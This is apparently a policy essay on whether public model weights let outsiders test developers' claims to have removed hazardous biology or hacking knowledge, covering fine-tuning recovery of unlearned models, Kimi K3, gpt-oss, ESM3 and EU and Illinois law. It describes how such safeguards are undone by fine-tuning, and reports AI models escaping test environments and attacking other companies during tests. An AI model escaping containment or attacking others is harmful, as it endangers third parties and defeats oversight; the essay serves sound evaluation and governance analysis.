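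An attacker who holds the weights can rescale them in this way before fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues also construct an example in which both of their measures of remaining information are zero, yet the model recovers in one training step. A developer therefore can't replace the fine-tuning test with this kind of measurement, so somebody has to pay for the test.

Testers also need a secure place to work, especially when they are trying to make a model better at hacking. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that K3 broke out of a UK AISI testing environment without any such training. Unlike some American models in similar incidents, it did not try to attack other companies' websites.

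### Finding something to test with

The best data for a recovery test is the material the developer removed, but developers rarely publish it. In biology, outsiders also have restricted access to substitute data because it is sensitive too. For example, researchers must apply to use WMDP's collection of hazardous papers.

Academics therefore often work with proxies. Glarou and Jaggi used medicine, which let them publish their code without helping anyone build a weapon. But a proxy can be a misleading guide to how hard hazardous knowledge is to recover, because medical text is much easier to find than good text on weaponizing a pathogen. *Beyond Forgetting* used WMDP's public questions, which are closer to the real subject. Developers can see those questions too, though, and may tune their removal method until the model gets them wrong.

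Cybersecurity is easier to test because defenders need the same knowledge as attackers and publish much of it. *PRIMUS* (Yu, Chiang et al., 2025) provides open datasets from the security company Trend Micro for several stages of training a language model on security. Someone testing K3.1 Pro could use them without permission and measure the effect with the public ExploitBench. But these datasets are text, and Moonshot also removed security tasks from the environments where the model learned by trial and error. Reversing that would require building new environments, which is slow, skilled work.

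### Licenses and the law

K3's license places few restrictions on testers who alter the model. Moonshot AI, the developer, expressly allows anyone to fine-tune K3 and pass on the altered version. A company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months, and very successful products must display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions. A university that publishes the altered model's answers goes beyond internal use as the license defines it, but the conditions still wouldn't affect it unless it ran that kind of business. The license does not require testers to show Moonshot their results before publishing.

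Other licenses are stricter. Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama models forbids using them to help develop weapons. A researcher who fine-tunes Llama on hazardous biology to test an unlearning method could arguably be in breach, even though the purpose is protective. Meta seems unlikely to sue over such a study, but a cautious university lawyer might still object.

To remove this kind of uncertainty, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that AI developers commit not to take legal action against people who test their systems in good faith, and not to suspend their accounts. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a related exemption that would have let researchers bypass technical protections to study AI systems. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from the companies' control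 over their own platforms, which copyright law did not govern. Longpre and colleagues' 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* calls for standard reports of flaws and for disclosure programs that protect the people who send them.

Most of these proposals matter less for open-weight models, because a tester has no account to lose and no technical protection to bypass. But a developer's promise not to sue does not bind a prosecutor, and weapons and export laws still apply to what a tester makes and shares. The Indian Express reports that China has proposed export controls that would restrict AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities. If the rules take effect as drafted, a Chinese researcher who restored K3.1 Pro's hacking ability might not be allowed to send the result to colleagues abroad.

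### Governments use the same route

An American agency can't easily make a Beijing company hand over a model, but it can test one that the company releases to everyone. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking as an open-weight model on November 6, 2025, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST published its test results on December 12. K2 Thinking solved 50.5% of the tasks on CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known flaws in web applications, and 40.0% on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges. GPT-5 solved 65.6% and 73.5%, respectively. CAISI also tested K2 Thinking on software engineering, science and mathematics, and for political censorship.

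CAISI and UK AISI moved faster on K3. Moonshot opened the model to users on July 16, 2026, and NIST published the two agencies' assessment a week later, four days before Moonshot's promised deadline for releasing the weights. Moonshot's hosting limited their tests, but they could still compare K3 with other models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the top US models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

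The simulated company network had about 20 machines, and the agencies estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to get through it. It had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a path for the attack. K3's one complete success in ten attempts is therefore weak evidence of how it would do against a company that was watching its network.

Neither assessment tested a removal claim or reported any fine-tuning. The agencies are still well placed to run recovery tests because they have private benchmarks, and UK AISI also has staff who helped write two of the main studies of data filtering. But the models in those studies had at most 6.9 billion weights.

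Private companies test public weights too. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports results from a copy of K3 that the company ran itself. The model did well on short technical tasks and was particularly good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack. This test also measured what K3 could do without further training.

### How long the answers took

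The table gives the delay between each claim and the earliest direct outside test of it, among the studies covered so far. It includes claims that a safeguard would survive fine-tuning. Papers are dated by the month they first appeared online.

| Claim | Made in | Outside answer | Published in | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU removes hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B | March 2024 | Łucki and colleagues recover most of it | September 2024 | 6 |
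| RepNoise withstands harmful fine-tuning | May 2024 | Qi and colleagues find settings where it fails | December 2024 | 7 |
| TAR withstands thousands of fine-tuning steps | August 2024 | Qi and colleagues restore most of the score | December 2024 | 4 |
| Evo 2 lacks knowledge of viruses that infect humans and animals | February 2025 | Wei and colleagues restore some ability, without a twin to compare | October 2025 | 8 |
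| *Deep Ignorance* models resist fine-tuning | August 2025 | None known | | 15 so far |
| OpenAI filtered hazardous data from gpt-oss | August 2025 | None known | | 15 so far |
| Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability | October 2026 | None known | | About 1 so far |

Li and colleagues never claimed that RMU would survive fine-tuning, so Łucki and colleagues' result refutes only the broader idea that the knowledge was gone. Other researchers had also extracted hazardous answers from RMU models by prompting, and the delay may have been shorter than six months.

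All four answers came from tests on models with about seven or eight billion weights, and K3.1 Pro is at least 350 times larger. If nobody has published an answer to a removal claim, it may be that nobody tried to recover the knowledge, or that somebody tried, failed and never wrote it up. Researchers have more reason to publish a broken safeguard than a failed attack. The lack of a published answer is therefore weak evidence that the claim is true.

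A company can replace a commercial model in less time than the four to eight months these tests took. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro 99 days after K3, so even a four-month test of K3 would have produced results after the company had replaced the model.

Outsiders can work much faster when a test is simple. Colville describes how Cohere Labs, the research arm of an AI company, found that one of Alibaba's Qwen models tried to send a line of text to an Alibaba server in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks. Other companies soon reproduced the finding and concluded that the behavior was more likely an accident than a deliberate backdoor. Public weights let outsiders check even this very rare behavior, as supporters say they should. But the testers only had to run the model and watch its network traffic. They didn't need hazardous data, repeated training runs or a matching model trained without filtering.

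### Weights that nobody can recall

Speed matters because a developer cannot take back weights once people have copied them. If an outsider finds that a closed model still has dangerous knowledge, the company can change the model or shut it off the same day. With an open-weight model, the company can only correct its next release. The Decoder reports that UK AISI has warned that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Ding and Anderson cite researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike, who said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries.

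A test on public weights can show that a removal claim was false only after the people the removal was supposed to stop have had access to the model. Publishing the test may also help them, because a paper that explains how to recover the missing ability shows them which method works and how much computing to buy. Without the paper, some attackers would have found the method themselves, but others would have given up or never tried.

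How much a publication helps an attacker depends on what it contains. A skilled attacker would probably have discovered within a day that ten harmless examples undo most of RMU's effect. Ready-made weights with the hazardous ability restored, however, would save an attacker nearly all the work. Maiwald and colleagues withheld theirs, but this weakens the case that anyone can check removal claims. A tester could instead publish the score and the cost, and give the full method only to the developer and a body such as UK AISI, which could confirm the result.

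Testing before release would deal with the more serious half of the objection. For example, a developer could train a few small models with the same filter and publish them first, so that outsiders could attack them for a few dollars each. It would be hard to predict the large model's results from the small ones, since the recovery cost rose with size in the protein study but not for Glarou and Jaggi's document filtering. Small models would also be little help in testing a claim like Moonshot's, because they would probably fail to exploit the Linux kernel with or without the filter.

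Moonshot already releases its models in stages. It put K3 on its own services 11 days before the promised release date for its weights (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*, 2026), and users had K3.1 Pro for 12 days before they could download it. The British and American agencies made good use of the first gap, but outsiders could not run a recovery test in either.

UK AISI has estimated that open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones. A company that waited another four to eight months for an outside test would double that lag, and few companies would agree to that. A prepared team could probably finish the test much sooner, since the delays in the table include the time it took academics to notice a method, choose to study it and write a paper. The training itself takes hours or days.

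That team would need the weights before the public got them. LMSYS evidently had early access to K3's, because it published its 12-hour fine-tuning run on the day its software support for K3 launched. It had also trained a smaller companion model to speed K3 up. If Moonshot can share an unreleased model with engineers who make it run faster, it can share one with people who try to restore its hacking ability. Z.AI, the developer of GLM-5.3, took a different precaution by warning organizations about weaknesses in their systems before it published that model's weights in August.

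Giving outside testers early access is the best available way to deal with the fact that released weights can't be recalled, but the developer has to grant that access. If it does, public weights mainly let others repeat the test after release.

Some developers may decide that the risk of publishing weights is too great. According to Ding and Anderson, Alibaba's latest flagship Qwen model has reduced offensive hacking ability, and the company released it without the weights. Withholding them keeps attackers from fine-tuning the ability back on their own machines, but it also prevents outsiders from running a recovery test to find out how much of the ability Alibaba removed.

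## What a test of an open model says about closed and later models

Alibaba keeps the weights of its flagship Qwen model private, but outsiders have run another of its models, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on their own machines. A tester who can't fine-tune the flagship could run a recovery test on Flash-Next instead. Whether the result applies to the flagship depends on what the two models share. The fourth step of the argument for public weights is the assumption that open models usually share enough with closed and later models for findings about the open ones to hold for the others.

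A tested model and another model can be related in four ways:

- Their weights are identical. Moonshot publishes the weights of K3.1 Pro and also sells access to the model through its own service.
- One is the other with further training. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 for longer.
- The developer trained them separately but used the same removal method on both.
- They come from the same developer, and outsiders know of no other connection.

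### The same weights behind a service

If a company serves the same weights that it publishes, any hazardous knowledge that a tester recovers from the download is also in the company's copy. Moonshot also offers K3.1 Pro Highspeed, which The Indian Express reports runs two to three times as fast as the standard model. An outsider can't tell from the name whether it uses the published weights. Giving both models the same prompts and comparing the answers would reveal large differences but could easily miss small ones.

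What users can get from a model also depends on the safeguards the company puts around it. A service can block a dangerous request before it reaches the model, but a downloaded copy comes without this protection. OpenAI warns businesses building on gpt-oss that they may need to add their own safeguards to match those in its products. The public copy is therefore usually easier to misuse than the served one.

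Web search can reverse this. According to OpenAI's model card, gpt-oss makes frequent factual errors partly because of its size, and browsing tends to reduce them because a model can look up what it doesn't know. It can look up hazardous facts in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues list search tools as one way dangerous text can reach the prompt, where their filtered models could use it. A recovery test might correctly find that the weights hold no such knowledge, while the same weights connected to a search engine still help someone who asks. The tester can measure this by connecting the downloaded model to a search tool, but the company's own tool may find more or block more.

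### A successor built on the tested model

If a recovery test finds hazardous knowledge in a model's weights, a successor built on that model will probably retain much of it, even after further training on other subjects. If the model was unlearned, a developer who keeps training it may even undo the unlearning by accident. Łucki and colleagues restored most of the hidden knowledge in unlearned models by training them on ten harmless examples.

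A finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability is less likely to hold for later versions than a finding that it has one, because later training can add the ability. K3.1 Pro scored more than twice as high as K3 on Moonshot's exploitation test, although Moonshot had removed security data from the new training. If an outside team had found in August that K3 was weak at exploiting software, it would have been right about K3, but the finding would have been a poor guide to K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched in October.

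This is only indirect evidence about removal claims, because Moonshot had never claimed to remove anything from K3. The rise shows that a low score can be temporary. Testing whether a removal still holds in a later model would require a filtered model and a successor that received the same filter.

Moonshot attributes the rise to better general coding data, which no filter for hazardous material would catch. Colville concludes that filtering slows gains in hacking ability but doesn't stop them while general coding ability keeps improving. In September, a report by Z.ai and the safety organization Concordia AI named filtering as a possible way to keep open models from giving attackers powerful tools. If Moonshot is right, each successor could be trained on data filtered the same way and still be better at hacking than the last.

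A finding that a model lacks certain biological facts would probably stay true of later models for longer than a finding that it lacks a skill, provided that the developer keeps filtering and the missing papers don't come back through some other source. Better coding data may teach a model to exploit a flaw it has never seen, but it won't teach the model what happened in a particular virology experiment.

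A developer can filter every document in its collection and still reintroduce the removed knowledge by training on answers from a model that read the unfiltered versions. Training on another model's answers can also leave hazardous knowledge out. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Claude models. The Decoder points out that Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain little about such hacking, and K3 could have learned general programming without learning much about exploits.

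The accusation may be false, and The Decoder offers this only as one explanation for K3's uneven scores. If it's true, K3 was weak at hacking because its teacher refused to answer some questions, and a successor with a less restricted teacher would not have the same weakness. Moonshot has such a teacher in the unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro. Examining K3's weights could not have revealed which model would help train its successor.

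### The same filter in another training run

OpenAI says it filtered the training data of its open model gpt-oss by reusing the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had made for GPT-4o, a closed model from 2024. Anyone can try to recover the missing knowledge from gpt-oss, while OpenAI controls what people can do to GPT-4o. Tests of gpt-oss therefore provide indirect evidence about GPT-4o's filters.

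A filter tends to make the same mistakes wherever it is used. If testers found that gpt-oss had learned a lot about one dangerous technique, and nothing in its later training explained this, the filter probably failed to recognize documents on that technique. It would then probably have let similar documents into GPT-4o's training data too.

How much hazardous knowledge got through a filter also depends on the data it was applied to. If a filter misses 2% of hazardous documents, a collection with 10,000 of them will keep 200, while one with 100,000 will keep 2,000. Those 2,000 would repeat many of the same facts, making them easier for the model to learn. The developer could also have set the filter more strictly for one model than for the other, even if both filters have the same name.

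A clean result for gpt-oss would be harder to interpret. OpenAI had also halved several biology datasets, so the result could not be attributed to the filter alone. Because gpt-oss was trained only on text, testing it can't show what GPT-4o, which also handles images, learned from them. OpenAI acknowledges that gpt-oss's lack of vision limits its use for laboratory work that depends on seeing things. That limit contributes to gpt-oss's safety but would not apply to GPT-4o.

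Model size also complicates the comparison. OpenAI trained two versions of gpt-oss on the same kind of data. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,000 short factual questions, the version with about 117 billion weights answered 16.8% correctly without browsing, the version with 21 billion answered 6.7%, and the closed o4-mini answered 23.4%. OpenAI says it expected this, because smaller models know less about the world.

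An academic group would probably choose the smaller version, which runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. If the group found little hazardous knowledge, that might be because a small model remembers few facts of any kind. A larger model trained with the same filter could have learned much more from the documents the filter missed. But testing a small model doesn't always make a filter look better than it is, since Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering took more away from larger protein models than from smaller ones.

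It is much more reasonable to apply an open model's test results to closed or later models when the developer documents the whole method. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, released their filtering code and the mixtures of training text along with the models, so outsiders can repeat the filtering.

The strong and weak filters also produced models with similar scores, so the method's effect doesn't seem to depend on chance variation in a single training run, at least for models of that size.

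A company that used this filter on a closed model could say so and publish the settings and the number of documents each stage removed. It could also train a small model on the same filtered data and release the weights. Outsiders would then know the method, and they could measure which documents the filter misses, attack the small model and make a reasonable estimate for the large one. They would still have to allow for differences in size, search tools and the data the company used in later training.

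Filtering would take the company little computing. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or about 2,900 chip-hours. Filtering ten times as much data would take about 29,000, compared with the 2.1 million chip-hours OpenAI used to train the larger gpt-oss model. A developer who leaves a closed model unfiltered probably has some other reason, such as customers who need what the filter would remove.

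### Only the developer in common

A test of an open model can be a poor guide to a closed one even when the two share a developer and a name. One example is ESM3, a model that can work with a protein's sequence, structure and function together. According to EvolutionaryScale's announcement, *ESM3*, the largest version has 98 billion weights, while the version the company released openly has 1.4 billion.

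The model card for that open version, *esm3-sm-open-v1*, reports that the company filtered the training set to remove data on viruses and some proteins from organisms on the US Department of Agriculture's list of dangerous agents and toxins. The company also removed potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does. A reader might well assume that the company had filtered the whole ESM3 family this way.

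The open version of ESM3 is the only one trained without viral sequences, according to Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) in *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*. The training data of the other three models, which have 1.4, 7 and 98 billion weights, included viral sequences. According to *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), ESM3's developer protects the two largest models by offering them only through its own service, which includes safety filtering.

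The difference in training data made the open version less accurate on viral proteins. The developers compared how well it and an unfiltered version of the same size predicted the effects of mutations in these proteins. The correlation with laboratory measurements was 0.17 for the open version and 0.28 for the unfiltered one. For other proteins, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.46. Someone who tested the open version and applied the result to the whole family would have underestimated the closed models' knowledge of viruses.

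The error could be larger for the biggest model. EvolutionaryScale says that larger models gain abilities that smaller ones lack. Bigot and colleagues tested this for viruses in ESMC, a related family of models also trained on viral proteins. They hid some of the letters in each protein and counted how many proteins from human viruses a model could reconstruct about as easily as ordinary cellular proteins. The share rose from about 5% at 300 million weights to about 17% at 6 billion.

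Virus families differed widely around that average. The share rose by roughly 60 points for papillomaviruses and retroviruses, but it stayed low for the families that include influenza and herpes viruses, even with the largest model. Bigot and colleagues suggest that it rose for retroviruses because many of their proteins have relatives in ordinary cells. A tester who extrapolated from a small model would therefore be roughly right about influenza and badly wrong about retroviruses, and could not know this without testing a large one.

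*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* treats the core functions of ESM3's three sizes as the same and studies the open version, because a bad actor could copy that one most easily. This is sensible for studying what someone could do with a download, but it would be a mistake to judge the risk from the larger versions by the open version's results on viruses.

Developers have good reasons to treat open and closed models differently. A company can't recall released weights, but it can watch a closed model for misuse, block requests and suspend accounts, so it has less need to remove hazardous knowledge from that model. Keeping that knowledge may also be profitable, because vaccine researchers and security firms have legitimate uses for it.

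OpenAI appears to have treated open and closed models differently, since it halved biology data for gpt-oss but not for the closed o4-mini. Moonshot said that it aims not to release open weights that would extend the frontier of hacking ability. This commitment covers only what it releases, and the company still has the unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro. Alibaba, however, reduced the hacking ability of a flagship model whose weights it keeps private. These few cases can't show what most developers do, but they show that a removal claim about an open model may exist because the model is open. Without further information, outsiders shouldn't extend such a claim to the developer's closed models.

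### The value of knowing which filter

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on whether the developer used the same method. Suppose that outsiders have tested an open model thoroughly and found it clean. They think there is a 60% chance that the developer's closed model had the same filter. If it did, they give it an 80% chance of being clean too, allowing for differences in size and data. If it did not, they give it 20%. The chance that the closed model is clean is then

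$$0.6\cdot 0.8+0.4\cdot 0.2=0.56$$

The chance rises to 80% if they then learn for certain that the developer used the same filter, and falls to 20% if they learn that it used no such filter.

More work on the open model can't achieve as much. Even if outsiders became certain that the filter always produces a clean model, whatever the model's size and training data, they still wouldn't know whether it was used on the closed model. The table compares these cases with one in which somebody recovers hidden knowledge from the open model, which lowers the chance that a closed model with the same filter is clean to 10%.

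| What outsiders learn | Chance that the closed model is clean |
|---|---|
| The open model looks clean | 56% |
| The filter works on every model | 68% |
| The filter failed on the open model | 14% |
| The open model looks clean, and the closed one had the same filter | 80% |
| The open model looks clean, and the closed one had no such filter | 20% |

With these numbers, finding that the filter failed on the open model lowers confidence in the closed model by 42 points, while finding that it worked perfectly raises confidence by only 12. Public weights are therefore more useful for casting doubt on a claim about a closed model than for supporting it. This holds only if outsiders think the two models are fairly likely to share a filter. If they thought the chance was only 10%, neither result would change their estimate much.

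The developer's staff could probably settle the question in an afternoon by looking up which filter they ran, with what settings and on which data. Nobody can work this out from the weights of a different model. A developer can publish the answer, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss and GPT-4o, but outsiders then have to trust it. For closed models, the fourth step of the argument holds only when outsiders have this information or when the company serves the same weights it published. For later models, it holds mainly when the test found that the knowledge was present.

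### Europe's rule for similar models

The European Union has a rule for arguing from one model's safety to another's. It appears in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that companies can sign and follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission explains that the chapter on safety and security concerns only the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. According to the chapter's text, which *AI Act Documents* reproduces, a company may treat a model as a "safe reference model" for a particular risk, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, under three conditions:

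1. The company put the model on the market before the chapter's publication, or has completed the Code's full risk assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent its report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models.
2. The company knows enough about the model, including its design, abilities and safeguards.
3. The company has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is unacceptable.

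It may then classify another model as "similarly safe or safer" if that model meets three further conditions:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin, on light-weight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The company may disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
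3. The company knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk, and has no other reason to think that the risk has increased.

The company must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model.

These conditions would rule out several of the bad inferences in this section. K3.1 Pro could not count as similar to K3 for cyberattacks, because its score more than doubled. A company could not use a small filtered model as the reference for a larger unfiltered one, because it would know their training data differed. The Code also treats a model with different tools or safeguards as a separate version, and applies these conditions to each version separately. Adding web search could therefore matter even if the weights stay the same.

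The rule also appears to prevent a company from using each new model as the reference for the next, which could let many small increases add up to a large one. A newer reference model must have gone through the full assessment, so a model doesn't qualify if the company skipped parts of its assessment by relying on similarity.

The condition about knowledge supports not relying on public weights alone. Under the Code, a company is presumed to know enough about any model it developed. It is presumed to know enough about someone else's model only if it has all the information needed for a full risk assessment, including the weights, so downloading a rival's open model would not be enough.

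The benchmark condition is weaker. Light-weight benchmarks may measure only the knowledge a model shows in its answers, and unlearning can lower a score while the knowledge stays in the weights. An unlearned model could therefore match the scores of a reference model that never learned the material. The Code expects a full assessment to test safeguards under attack, including by fine-tuning, but a company uses the similarity rule partly to avoid a full assessment. The third condition should still stop a company from using the rule if it knows its unlearning is fragile, but a company that never ran a recovery test might not know.

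Classifying a model as similarly safe also reduces outside scrutiny. The company no longer has to bring in independent evaluators for that risk or publish a summary of its report on the model. Other people can still test an open-weight model, but the company's comparison may be the only basis for the safety claim about a closed one, and outsiders may not see it. The AI Office can ask for the evidence, because companies that sign the Code must keep records of their evaluations and safeguards and provide them on request.

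Public weights could still affect a closed model through this rule. Suppose a company uses its own open model as the reference for a closed one, and outsiders then recover weapons knowledge from the open model. If the result gives reasonable grounds to think the risk is unacceptable, the open model can no longer serve as the reference, and the company has six months to find another reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. Six months is nearly twice the time Moonshot took to replace K3 with K3.1 Pro, so a company moving at that pace could have replaced the closed model before the deadline.

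## What legal access reaches that public weights do not

A law can give a public authority the power to demand some of what outside testers lack, such as a closed model's weights or a developer's filtering records. The European Union has had such a law in force since August 2026, and Illinois will soon impose a narrower requirement.

### What the law now allows

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also assess and reduce the dangers those models pose. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since August 2, 2026.

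Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can start by requesting the documentation the Act requires a provider to draw up, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance. The provider has to answer and can be fined for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Data filtering is one way to reduce a systemic risk, so the Commission could probably make a provider that relied on it hand over the filter's settings and the number of documents it removed.

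*Article 92* of the Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may include the weights, the source code, the machines that host the model and the means to change the model's state while it runs, up to everything the company's own employees can access. The provider may not leave technical obstacles in place that would seriously hamper the evaluation, and the Commission can order it to switch off logging so that it can't watch what evaluators try. The regulation doesn't mention fine-tuning, but an evaluator with the weights and no such obstacles could run a recovery test, which an evaluator limited to the developer's interface usually could not.

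Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can then ask the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is initial evidence that the provider broke the law. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

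So far the Commission has mainly requested information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, a Saturday, and describes two sets of requests. In one, the Commission asked developers of advanced models about security, independent testing and monitoring after release. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies about their training data and copyright.

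In September, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had attacked other companies during tests, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). On November 9 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the AI Office was still analysing the first replies and had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the incidents. She admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). By early December the Commission had apparently not announced an evaluation of any model, and none of the reported questions concerned a removal claim.

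Illinois relies on private auditors instead. Its governor signed Senate Bill 315 on July 7, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the full text of the law, places its main duties on developers that build very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year and publish the auditor's report with redactions. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer can require the auditor to view them on its premises and forbid copying.

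The audit checks whether a company follows its own safety framework and meets the law's other requirements, not what its models can do. If the company promised data filtering in its framework, the auditor would look for evidence that it had filtered the data. The auditor doesn't have to fine-tune the model to see whether the knowledge comes back.

The Illinois law also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, which could cover a false removal claim. But it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a developer that had never run a recovery test might use that defense. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than an AI model. Much of what biology filters remove comes from published papers, so a developer could argue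 that the ban doesn't cover a false claim to have removed it.

Neither the UK nor the US federal government has a comparable law, so UK AISI and CAISI depend on public weights or on the developer's consent. With consent, the two agencies tested American closed models with their safeguards switched off when they compared them with K3. But a developer can refuse, and the newest federal arrangement doesn't change that. On September 29, 2026, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a White House accord on internal controls, external auditors and board oversight. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, September 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable. In Britain, the government's *Artificial intelligence update* (September 2026) lists no bill on frontier AI, though a parliamentary committee called for an AI law a week later.

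### The two routes compared

The table sets public weights beside the EU's powers, which go further than the Illinois law.

| Question | Public weights | EU powers |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone test before release? | No | Perhaps; lawyers dispute it |
| Can testers reach closed models? | No | Yes, including the weights |
| Can they use the unfiltered twin? | Only if the developer publishes it | Its test results, probably; the twin itself, perhaps |
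| Can they see filter and data records? | Only what the developer publishes | Yes, to assess compliance |
| What happens if the claim is false? | Bad publicity | Fines, required changes, withdrawal |
| Can testers handle hazardous data safely? | It depends on each tester | Yes, under a duty of confidentiality |
| Who can test? | Anyone with the means | AI Office staff and experts the Commission appoints |
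| Can others repeat the result? | Yes, on the same file | Only if the Commission gives them access |
| Does it work for developers abroad? | Yes, if they publish weights | Only if they comply or have something to lose in the EU |

The worst weakness of public weights is that nobody can recall them, and testing before release would deal with it. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the AI Act exempts research, and lawyers argue that this puts testing out of the Act's reach, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The dispute is about agents that escaped during tests, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. If the lawyers are right, a company could probably also refuse to hand over an unreleased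 model.

Staged releases partly avoid this problem. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own services for 12 days before it published the weights. If customers in the EU could use it during that time, the model was arguably already on the market and the Commission could have asked for access. But the AI Office was still working through the replies to its first requests 11 weeks after sending them, so it would have to move much faster to finish an evaluation in 12 days.

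Article 92 may not cover the unfiltered twin, because it gives access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned" and a company could object that a version it never released is another model. The Commission could still ask for the twin's test results under Article 91. In Moonshot's case, these would show which tasks each version solved, and so whether two tasks accounted for the reduction. But the Commission would still be relying on the company's own test. A developer that never trained a twin would have nothing to hand over, and none of the three articles clearly lets the Commission order it to train one.

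Legal access adds the most by reaching records of filtering. Knowing whether a closed model had the same filter as a tested open model can matter more than any further test of the open one. The Commission could find out by asking the company in writing, if the company had kept the records, either because the law required it or as its own practice.

Confidentiality makes stronger tests possible. Experts the Commission appoints must protect whatever they see, so a developer could give them the documents it removed, which are the best data for a recovery test. Publishing those documents would defeat the purpose of removing them. However, the public may never learn the test results. The Commission did not even name the companies that received its first requests.

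Public weights let far more people test a model than legal access does. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety. The scientific panel adds 60 experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, but they have many other subjects to cover. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider whether that person had a contract with any provider in the previous 12 months. This is sensible, but many people who know how to attack a model's safeguards work for AI companies or under contract to them.

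Public weights also let researchers check each other. Qi and colleagues repeated the TAR developers' own attacks on the published models and showed that the safeguard was much weaker than the developers had reported. If TAR had protected a closed model that one appointed expert examined once, the expert could easily have seen the attacks fail and reported that the safeguard worked, and nobody else could have found the mistake.

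The case for public weights is strongest for developers abroad, although the law formally covers them. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission also sent requests to Chinese companies, and that an open license doesn't exempt the developer of a model with systemic risk. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the Illinois law covers practically every major developer in the world because their models are accessible in the state.

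These laws can be hard to enforce against a company outside the EU. If a company like Moonshot had no staff, offices or bank accounts there and ignored a request for access, the Commission could fine it but might never collect the money. It could also bar the company's service from the EU market, but Europeans could still download the weights from a server elsewhere. Testers anywhere can fine-tune published weights without the company's cooperation. They still can't get the unfiltered version or the records, and nobody else can either if the law can't reach the company.

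### Should public weights replace legal access?

The signatories of the July letter on open weights do not propose giving up legal access, so the argument here for replacing it is a reconstruction. A legal power depends on the office that uses it, and the AI Office has few staff, works slowly and keeps much of what it learns secret. Companies can also lobby it or take it to court. Once weights are public, anyone can test the model, so the office cannot end the investigation by quietly dropping it.

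Publication could also put pressure on developers of closed models. If customers and governments believed removal claims only when the weights were public, developers with true claims would have a reason to publish. Those who kept their weights private would attract suspicion, and there would be less need for legal access.

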